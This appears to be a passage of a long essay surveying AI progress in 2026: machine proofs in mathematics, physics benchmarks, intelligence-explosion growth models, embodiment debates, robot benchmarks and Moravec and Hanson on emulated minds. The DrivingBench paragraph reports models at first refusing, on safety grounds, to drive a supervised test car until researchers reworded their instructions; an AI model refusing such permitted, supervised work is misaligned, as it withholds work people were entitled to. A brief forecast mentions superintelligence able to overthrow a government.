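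The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics confirmed the proof the next day, using several independent checking programs. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

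An unaided person may also have proved the hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had been showing to other mathematicians for months. They are still working through it. If the proof is right, the hypothesis was within reach of at least one human mind, and Claude stands out mainly for its speed.

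The originality of the machines' work matters for the same reason. In October OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that this earlier proof used many things people had "toyed with" but had never managed to put together. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance. A machine that combines known ideas faster and more persistently than people might count only as what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence. One that finds ideas people would never have had is closer to a quality superintelligence. Mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can say which kind of machine produced it.

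The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October, may already contain such an idea. The conjecture concerns problems such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method quickly finds good approximate answers. The conjecture implies that for a whole class of such problems, doing even slightly better is NP-hard, so as far as anyone knows, no fast program can do it in every case. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. In messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026), she says the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and calls the construction "alien craziness". She also says the paper is so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, which suggests that the system was still much worse than specialists at explaining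 the theorem, even though it had surpassed them at proving it.

That proof was one of a large batch. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of the results took about three hours of computing. The model evidently didn't reach a publishable result on most of the problems. But it could keep going after thousands of failures, whereas a mathematician can make a serious attempt at only a few hard problems in a career.

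The 3SUM result, also from October, came from closer collaboration between people and a machine. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and decades of research had improved on it only marginally. Many computer scientists assumed that the exponent could not be lowered, and used this assumption to argue that dozens of other problems were hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lower it to 1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. They also lower the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

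Claude discovered the algorithm. It starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 for multiplying large tables of numbers, and skips the operations that contribute only to entries nobody needs. Researchers already knew how to convert 3SUM and the shortest-path problem into multiplications of this kind. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success, starting from a different formula. They then simplified and strengthened what Claude had found. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, and overheads would probably cancel even that. The result matters because it removes a barrier many experts had believed in.

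AI progressed faster in mathematics than in chess partly because of how the systems were built. Small teams built the early chess programs for that one game, while the models that now prove theorems come from a general training process that companies spend billions of dollars to improve. Improvements to that process help with geometry and number theory at the same time. Proofs are also easy to check, so a model can learn by the trial and error described earlier without waiting for results from the outside world.

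### Physics, where the calculation comes last

In theoretical physics, only part of the job has these advantages. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in areas from fluid flow to black holes. Most require finding a known technique and adapting it to a new case. A typical problem takes a world expert up to about a day, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. Each has a definite answer that is hard to guess. The AI systems got no human hints, but they could search the web and write programs.

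OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of $2.33. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human experts' solutions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The other three systems solved 34, 27 and 21, so models on the market at the same time spanned much of the scale. With web search switched off, Astra still solved 46, apparently because it had memorised much of the research literature.

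No single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of these problems, but Astra matched each expert in that expert's own field and could also work in all the others. This supports Chandra and colleagues' conclusion that some models may already surpass the best researchers at concrete calculation.

However, AI working on its own has not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Physicists have to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a problem with an answer before they can calculate anything. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, AI systems that try to invent new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. Unlike good researchers, the systems are also bad at finding an easier problem that is just as interesting when the original proves too hard. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify these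 impressions and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

### Learning on the job

Employees improve with practice. If a manager corrects a new accountant's mistake on Monday, the accountant will usually avoid it on Tuesday, and after a year will know hundreds of things about the firm that nobody has written down. But the numbers that make up a language model normally stay fixed once its developers release it. The model can consult notes or records of earlier conversations, but otherwise it starts each new task as the same model.

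Patel considers today's models seriously handicapped by their lack of basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster says that this makes them less productive and that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. This is one observer's judgement, not a test result, but it carries some weight because Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and has no obvious motive to exaggerate the models' weaknesses.

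*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't carry over far beyond mathematics and coding. A model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The physics results partly fit this pattern, since the models did best on problems that were already well defined. So AI takes very different amounts of time to cross the human range in different skills, and in some it hasn't finished crossing.

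### What happens when AI does the research?

Past crossing times could be a poor guide to future ones if AI begins to improve itself. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

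Whether there would be an explosion depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that the quality of AI software grows as total research effort to the power r:

quality = (total effort so far)^r

Quality here means the amount of useful thinking that a company can get out of a fixed set of chips. To double it, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But if AI does all the research, the work also goes faster. When quality doubles, twice as much AI research can run on the same chips. Each doubling therefore takes

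2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the previous one.

If r is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much work as the last but gets done at twice the speed, so it takes 0.79 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much work and takes 1.35 times as long. The next table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Total for ten doublings |
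|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months | about 53 years |

Ten doublings multiply quality by about a thousand. With r at 1.5, even an infinite number of doublings would take less than five years, so the model must break down before then as some other limit takes over. With r at 0.7, progress keeps slowing but never stops.

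Researchers estimate r by comparing how much a kind of software has improved with how much effort went into it, and their results fall on both sides of 1. For the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records, a group at the research institute Epoch AI, including Ege Erdil, estimated r at about 0.8. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), use a middle value of 1.2 for AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at the top, about 40% less time. The range is wide enough to leave open whether there would be an explosion at all. The true value may also fall over time, as researchers use up the easier ideas.

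### Would there be enough chips?

The model assumes that twice as much AI research gets results twice as fast. But AI researchers test many of their ideas by training AI models, which takes a lot of computing power. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each of them could run only a thousandth as many experiments.

Suppose that, because of the shortage of chips, doubling software quality speeds up research by only 41%. With r at 1.5, each doubling still requires 1.59 times as much work as the last one, but it now takes 1.12 times as long. Progress gradually slows instead of exploding, even though r is the same as before.

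Better researchers could get round some of the shortage by choosing more promising experiments, trying ideas on small models first, and noticing mistakes before wasting a long training run. It is unclear how much this would help. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the question using data from four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They found that additional research labour could easily make up for scarce computing power under one set of assumptions, but could hardly do so at all under another.

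AI's recent speed in mathematics may therefore be a misleading guide to its progress in AI research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) uses AI's progress on checkable problems to predict what it will soon do in AI research. AI research does resemble those problems in that developers can often measure whether a new training method works. But checking a proof needs only a computer, while testing a training method at full scale can occupy a large data centre for weeks.

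Some direct evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent three months inside Anthropic assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research and published its findings in November 2026. A section title in Patel's interview with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, reproduced in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), describes the result as a doubling of AI progress. So the feedback that Good described has probably begun. But we can't infer from one doubling in speed whether the next will come sooner or later, and the model gives very different futures for the two cases.

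### A sudden explosion in one place

In the most dramatic version of the argument, a single project improves itself in secret for a few weeks and becomes more powerful than the rest of the world. Robin Hanson has argued against this since a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought it likely. Hanson expects that machines may one day make the whole economy grow far faster, but he objects to the idea that one small team could do this alone.

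In Hanson's view, ability comes from a great many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and no single insight supplies most of them. Different groups discover different pieces, then buy, copy or imitate what the others have. Companies and cities have always used their gains to improve themselves further, and none has left the rest of the world behind within weeks. To do so, an AI project would have to find something worth more than everyone else's improvements combined and keep it from spreading.

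Yudkowsky's side can answer that software differs from a city because a company can copy an improved model onto all its chips in an afternoon. If the company keeps the model private, its rivals have nothing to imitate. The most impressive mathematics of 2026 did come from models that the public could not use.

On the whole, though, the events of 2026 look more like Hanson's account. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and by November Alpöge, at its competitor Anthropic, had announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and, with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, a stronger Navier–Stokes solution. In the physics test, the two companies' models were only three problems apart. The two weakest systems, which anyone can download, solved about half as many problems as the leaders, so not every developer is at the frontier, but more than one company is. This could change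 if r is well above 1, because a lead of a few months would then matter more and more as the doublings got shorter.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The year's results have changed some people's minds. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. On 13 November, Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Patel expected automated AI research to then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Patel calls this superintelligence, but by the definition used here it would be the top of the human range, with superintelligence still some way beyond it.

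Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, expects it even sooner. In lectures reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that AI will start to automate AI research as it has automated mathematics, and that much faster progress will probably follow within a year or two. He told Patel there was a reasonable chance that AI would be much better than people at almost everything within a year. According to Patel, Christiano gives a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow a government in that time.

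Others expect a longer wait. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for a ceiling close to human ability, think AI will take decades to transform the economy. Erdil takes a middle position. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. The two agreed that their estimates were not very far apart and that even a 20% chance called for serious preparation.

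They differ more about what will happen if there is no early explosion. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave well over a decade in which machines surpass people at some kinds of work but still cannot replace them at others. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For the same year, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed. The games will be a useful test of the ability Patel finds missing, because finishing a long, unfamiliar game requires a player to keep learning from mistakes for many hours.

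## Does an intelligent system need a body?

People who say that intelligence requires a body may mean that a mind needs one to learn about the world, to think, or only to act. A robot that folds laundry needs arms to do the job, but the AI controlling it may not have needed them to become intelligent, and might think just as well with them disconnected. An AI could be a counterexample to one of these claims but not the others.

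### The case for embodied minds

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against bodiless AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers at the time were trying to write down human knowledge as facts and rules, but Dreyfus thought most of what people know doesn't take that form. Someone who walks into a kitchen to make tea ignores the colour of the tiles and notices that the kettle is empty. A program with a million facts about kitchens has to work out which ones matter. If it uses rules to do this, it needs more rules to decide when those rules apply. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, with needs and practised skills, so a thirsty person notices the kettle without searching through facts.

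Neural networks learn from examples instead of hand-written rules, so part of this objection doesn't apply to them. In a new introduction to the book in 1992, Dreyfus still thought that a network learning from its own experience would need a humanlike body, with human needs and vulnerability to injury, to learn to make the connections that people make.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks came to a similar view by building machines. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he described robots with no central map or plan. One layer of control kept a robot from bumping into things, the layer above made it wander, and another sent it toward distant places. The robot didn't need a stored description of the room because it could look at the room. Brooks pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that see and move well, then very little time to add language and expert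 knowledge. He inferred that reasoning would be fairly simple to build once a machine could cope with the physical world. According to a profile of Brooks in Deccan Herald, his group at MIT began work in 1993 on Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to learn from its surroundings rather than from coded instructions.

The embodied cognition school holds that the body takes part in thought itself. A child learning the word "heavy", for example, feels a full bottle pull their arm down and fails to lift a bag of shopping off the floor. After enough attempts, the child tenses before lifting anything that looks heavy, and is surprised when an empty carton flies upward. The child connects the word with all of these experiences. On the embodied view, an adult who hears about a heavy suitcase partly reactivates the same systems for gripping and bracing, and uses them even to understand a heavy responsibility.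 By the same reasoning, a machine that had only read the word would learn which other words go with it, but not what it means.

This example conflates the ability to reason about weight, the ability to lift things, and knowledge of how strain feels. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will bear a 40-tonne lorry without having felt a weight close to that, and experience of lifting lighter things wouldn't improve the calculation.

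Some kinds of learning seem to require movement, at least in animals. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions in a small carousel. One kitten in each pair walked and pulled the carousel round while the other rode in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when someone lowered them toward a surface, and they avoided an apparent drop. The kittens that had ridden did neither, because they hadn't learned to use sight to guide their movements. The experiment is good evidence about learning to move, but little evidence about other kinds of learning.

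### What models learn from text and images

The models that proved theorems and solved physics problems in the previous section had no bodies. They learned mainly from text and images, followed by trial and error on computers. Their success refutes the claim that every mind needs a body of its own to reason about abstract subjects. Machines also mastered advanced mathematics before they could reliably load a dishwasher, which is not the order of progress Brooks expected. Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules has held up better, because developers got these results only after they stopped trying to write down human knowledge that way.

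Language models still depend heavily on human bodies, because the people who wrote their training text learned about the world by lifting things, dropping them and tripping over them. Minds with no access to the physical world could never have discovered that lead is heavier than cork, but once somebody has written this down, a reader can learn it without holding either. People blind from birth know that ripe tomatoes are red and that orange is more like red than like blue, largely because sighted people talk about colours.

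Second-hand knowledge may leave out what people have learned by using their hands but never put into words. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They asked language models to rate about 4,400 words on features such as how emotionally arousing each one is, how strongly people experience it through sight, and how much it involves the hands. They compared the models' ratings with people's. The two matched well on features unrelated to the senses, less well on sensory features, and worst on features involving movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on visual features.

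These were GPT-4-generation models, so the size of the gap is out of date. But adding pictures reduced the visual part of the gap without giving the models a body, which suggests that they had lacked a kind of data that cameras and other instruments can supply.

The study can't show whether a model with perfect ratings would know what strain feels like. Perhaps nothing without muscles could. That would be a real difference between such a mind and ours, but it would not stop the model from designing a crane.

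### Do models need to see the world?

Under the current form of the embodied view, an intelligent system needs something less than a body. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that AI needs a world model, which is an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the AI acted differently. He doubts that text alone can provide one. He estimates that the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model.

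Children born blind receive none of this visual data and can grow up to reason as well as anyone else, so the quantity of data passing through the eyes can't be what makes people intelligent. A mind may still need some senses, since these children have hearing and touch.

In *From Words to Worlds* (2025), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called language models "wordsmiths in the dark". She pointed out that even leading models that could process images rarely did better than chance at estimating distances and sizes or at mentally rotating objects. Her company, World Labs, builds models that generate and interpret three-dimensional worlds.

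Neither researcher claims that an AI must have its own body. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which follows LeCun's approach, learned almost entirely by watching. It trained on more than a million hours of video and then on only about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple grasping movements for robot arms in laboratories it had never seen.

General-purpose models have also improved at such tasks since Li's essay. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, players must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it without instructions. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players. It scored 62.7% when connected to the games through the standard software instead of OpenAI's own. Even the lower score would be hard to reach without learning how a new environment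 responds to actions. But the games are small, closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

Driving a real car leaves less room for error. In a 2026 experiment called DrivingBench, researchers gave four general-purpose models camera images from a real car and let them control its steering and speed on a course marked with cones. A person sat inside, ready to brake. Chip.pl's *Modele językowe dostały do prowadzenia prawdziwy samochód* (2026) reports that some models, Astra in particular, at first refused to drive on safety grounds, and the researchers had to reword their instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol then covered about 6% of the course and Grok 4.6 about 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from one attempt to the next but never finished. Astra failed once, then completed all 134.7 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds.

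That is about 1.5 kilometres an hour, much slower than walking, and one completed course is a very small sample. But nobody had specifically taught Astra to drive, and it learned enough from one failure to finish. LeCun and Li may well be right that richer sensory training would produce better drivers with less effort. But it no longer looks reasonable to make the stronger claim that a model trained mainly on text and images can't understand physical space at all.

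### Moravec's paradox

In the late 1960s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs could already solve calculus problems about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec judged this much worse than a six-month-old baby's performance. The contrast remained in 1995, when computers could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but no robot could see and grasp the pieces as well as an average person. This reversal of what people find easy and hard is known as Moravec's paradox.

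Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors competed for hundreds of millions of years to see and move better, and became extremely good at both. We rarely notice these skills because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and we do it badly, but until recently we had no competitors to compare ourselves with, so we couldn't see how badly. Moravec estimated that matching the retina alone would take a billion calculations a second, about what an average supercomputer could do in 1995.

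Brooks told nearly the same evolutionary story, but he also concluded from it that a machine must master perception and movement before it can reason. The story is a good reason to expect those abilities to be hard to build, but it doesn't show that they must come first, because engineers can build abilities in a different order than evolution did.

Physical skills also have less training data. The internet contains trillions of words, but nobody has a comparable record of the forces in people's fingers as they button a shirt. Physical practice is also slower and can cause damage. A model can attempt a million proofs on a computer overnight, while a robot learning to handle real plates has to practise in real time and breaks some of them.

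### What robots can do now

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* tested nine general-purpose models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models controlled it by writing and running code, while a separate program kept it balanced. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep its notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

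GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing any packages. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack between them, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine.

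Most of the trouble was with grasping. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In an additional test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although they had been told in the instructions that it was fragile.

Specialised robot models do better at handling objects, but their results are uneven too. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's figures, which come from several different robots and hands:

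| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking an object up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| General picking and placing with a two-fingered gripper | 74.2% |
| Picking an object up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Closing or opening a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The two light-bulb results show that precise alignment is the hard part. The robot has to line up the thread before it can screw a bulb in, but a bulb it unscrews is already lined up.

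In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) introduced the next version on 10 November as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns images and instructions into movements. Humanoid Apollo 2 robots used it in trials on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where they took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and arranged them in trays in the order each car required. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a 96% success rate after several weeks of additional training.

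A 96% success rate is impressive for a robot, but a factory may need much better. If that rate applied to each part separately and the errors were independent, a robot would fill a 20-part tray without a mistake only 44% of the time. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, DeepMind's Kanishka Rao says that the last 4% will be hard to eliminate. Carolina Parada, who leads its robotics work, says that developers must trade accuracy at particular jobs against the range of jobs a robot can do.

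### Is the problem in the hands or the brain?

Brooks, who did much to promote embodied AI, is now one of the best-known critics of humanoid robots. He argued in a September 2025 essay that they will not learn human dexterity from videos, because video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In one demonstration he cites, a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long as usual to take out a match and light it, even though they could see normally. Researchers have good ways to store and share pictures and words, but nothing comparable for touch. Brooks, whose students have built many robot hands, told Deccan Herald he was "very convinced that humanoid robots are not going to have human-level manipulation."

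Other roboticists have found that vision can substitute for touch more often than they expected. The engineer Benjie Holson designed household challenges that he thought existing methods couldn't handle, including putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he describes learning that the company Physical Intelligence had done both with robots that had no force sensors. People had operated the robots remotely through each task hundreds of times, and a model had learned from the recordings. So the robots' hands were already good enough for at least these tasks when a person controlled them.

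The software that connects a model to a robot can matter as much as the model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and the median time was 16.6 minutes. New controls, used with the same model and arms, let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at once instead of stopping to think after each one. It then succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes, and the average AI cost per attempt fell from $164 to under $13.

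General-purpose and specialised models also fail at different tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes Astra's results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra did very well at arranging numbered tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. The best specialised models were better at precise movement but failed when the meaning of the instructions changed. Brooks was therefore too dismissive when he said, in Samuel Greengard's *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?*, that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. Understanding the job is one of those problems, though language models have solved it sooner than the rest.

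Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, agrees that planning is no longer the main obstacle. In Dir.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение*, he calls the remaining problem the "last millimetre", the mismatch between what the model perceives and what the robot does, and expects the industry to solve it within a year or two. Unitree sells humanoids, so Wang has reason to be optimistic, but the Robocurve result suggests that some of the gap can close quickly without better hands. Tasks that depend on feeling an object begin to slip may take longer.

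### One mind, many bodies

A person has one body for life, but a model in a data centre can use a robot as a tool for a particular job without residing in it. Copies of the model can control a thousand robots at once while other copies work on mathematics with no robot at all. In 2026, people connected various versions of Astra to robot arms, a car and a simulated humanoid.

Companies are designing robots on this basis. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can coordinate several robots at once and adapt to a new kind of robot within hours. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, predicts that AI agents may soon be able to use any internet-connected robot, much as they now use software.

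Delay limits this arrangement in practice. A glass falling off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, while Astra pauses for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Astra is also far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot would probably need a small model of its own in case the connection failed. On Mars, where a signal from Earth takes 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, a robot would need much more intelligence on board.

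Engineers therefore often divide the work between a large model, which decides where to go and what to pick up, and a smaller controller near the motors, which keeps the robot upright. The controller works somewhat like the spinal reflexes that pull a hand off a hot stove before the brain reacts. In a July 2026 study, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. The humanoid in the November test had such a controller for balance. A robot built this way has some skills of its own, but the large model directing it can disconnect from it at any time.

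### Human shape or special shape?

If an AI can use any body, its owners will choose the one that does the job most cheaply. The best argument for a human shape, which Rao credits to Asimov, is that such a robot fits into places built for people. It can also use their tools. Moravec adds that it should be able to use stairs, or it will be stuck on one floor. One general design could do many jobs, so manufacturers could make it in large numbers and lower its price. Developers can also train it on the huge amount of existing video of people at work, which is harder to apply to a machine with wheels and four arms.

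The argument for specialised machines is that most jobs don't need a whole human body. A dishwasher cleans plates without hands, and a robot vacuum gets under a sofa because it is flat. Legs add cost and can fail, and a heavy robot that loses its balance can hurt someone. Brooks told Deccan Herald that he wouldn't go within three feet of a humanoid. He expects the useful robots of the future to have wheels and several arms, even if people still call them humanoids. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* also says that no single robot suits every task, and describes different machines handing work to one another.

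Specialised machines far outnumber humanoid robots. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* cites a forecast that nearly 60,000 humanoids will ship in 2026, about three times as many as the year before. Revenue is forecast at $1.6 billion, or roughly $27,000 per robot. Factories install more than 500,000 industrial robots a year, mostly arms. According to Epoch AI, the large majority of industrial robots now in use follow scripted routines or have a human operator.

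A humanoid could still be worth buying for work that changes too often to justify a specialized machine. Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, told Deccan Herald that robots don't need human-level dexterity to be valuable. A robot half as fast as a person might pay for itself by working through the night, and it could switch to a different job the next week.

A human shape is useful to a robot for as long as its surroundings are designed for people. A company that builds a new warehouse only for machines can leave out the stairs and door handles, and put the shelves wherever its robots can reach them. Homes will change more slowly, since people have to live in them. That makes the home one of the best long-term markets for humanoids, although household tasks such as laundry are difficult for them.

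## Would digital minds keep simulated bodies?

A digital mind without a robot body can still have a simulated one. If the mind decides to pick up a cup, a computer calculates where the hand goes and how the cup feels. A simulated body never wears out, but it uses computing power and memory that could run something else. Whether that is a good use of them depends on how well the mind would work without the body.

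### Moravec's diver

*Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) starts with a person who still has an ordinary body and wears a harness. The harness controls everything they see, hear, feel, smell and taste, and measures their every movement. When it connects to a distant robot, the wearer sees through the robot's cameras and feels what it touches. When it connects to a computer that simulates a body and its surroundings, the wearer seems to be in a place that doesn't exist.

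Moravec then imagines removing the biological parts one at a time. As the person's muscles and senses weaken with age, engineers connect the nerves directly to the electronics, which makes the harness and most of the body unnecessary. When the brain begins to fail too, they replace it bit by bit with electronic parts that work at least as well. In the end the whole mind runs on hardware and can move from one machine to another like any other program.

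This person keeps the sense of having a body at every stage, and Moravec thinks a human mind couldn't cope without it. As evidence, he cites the sensory deprivation tank, where a person floats in salt water at body temperature, in darkness and silence, with almost nothing to feel, smell or taste. He reports that people begin to hallucinate after twelve hours, as if the mind were a television on an empty channel, turning up the amplification until it sees patterns in the noise. In a later version of the argument, *The Senses Have No Future* (1997), he concludes that a transplanted mind needs a consistent set of sensations and movements to stay sane. These could come from a robot or a simulation.

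The sensory deprivation tank is better evidence that people need some input than that they need a body. It takes away sight, sound and touch together, so we can't tell whether having someone to talk to would have been enough. People who have no movement or feeling below the neck can stay sane, though they still see, hear and talk. But even in the tank, the brain receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut. An emulated brain without a simulated body would get none of these, so it would be more deprived than a person in the tank. Nobody knows how it would react, so anyone starting up a human emulation would have good reason to give it a simulated body first.

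A chess program doesn't need a simulated body. It works with a compact mathematical description of positions and moves, which includes neither wooden pieces nor the opponent's stare. If it draws a board on a screen, the drawing is for the human player and doesn't affect its choice of move. Moravec imagined similar programs for mathematics, physics and business that had become at least as clever as people. This was speculation in 1992, but the models that proved theorems in 2026 already fit part of the description. They have never needed a simulated body, though they can write convincingly about headaches because their training text mentions them so often.

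Moravec then puts both kinds of mind into one economy. In this distant future, most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network, and its inhabitants sell their work to pay for memory and computing time. Those that earn too little shrink and disappear, or merge with others. Moravec compares an emulated human to a diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins. Other programs have to appear to the human as animals or demons, data as books or treasure chests, and accounting entries as gold coins. The human has to pay both for this scenery and for running the parts of the mind that turn it back into ideas.

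Moravec expects many humans to cut these costs in stages. They first replace the simulated body, and the parts of the mind that interpret raw sensation, with a simpler program that supplies only the details a person would have noticed. Someone entering a room would still be aware of a friend's face and the smell of coffee, but no computer would have calculated how the light fell on every floor tile. The humans would still be at a disadvantage, because colours and places are a clumsy way to represent most information. They might therefore buy programs from the AIs to replace some of their innermost thought processes, and later more of them. The resulting mind has no trace of a body and, in Moravec's words, "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

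Moravec also estimates that a human brain would need less than 10¹⁵ bits of storage, or about 125 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of large hard drives. He supposes that a body and its immediate surroundings would need a thousand times more, or about 10¹⁸ bits. A city of a million such people would take up 10²⁴ bits, enough to hold a billion minds without bodies.

The factor of a thousand is an assumption, and a very generous one if the simulation can be crude. A big video game today, with a landscape to walk around in, takes up perhaps 150 gigabytes, about a thousandth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

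### Hanson's virtual offices

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) also describes emulated humans in a harshly competitive economy, but they keep simulated bodies. Hanson assumes engineers will learn to make emulations, or ems, cheaply, perhaps within a century, and asks what would follow. An employer who needs a thousand programmers can train one excellent em and copy it a thousand times. With so many workers available, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. A typical em thinks roughly a thousand times faster than a human and works perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day.

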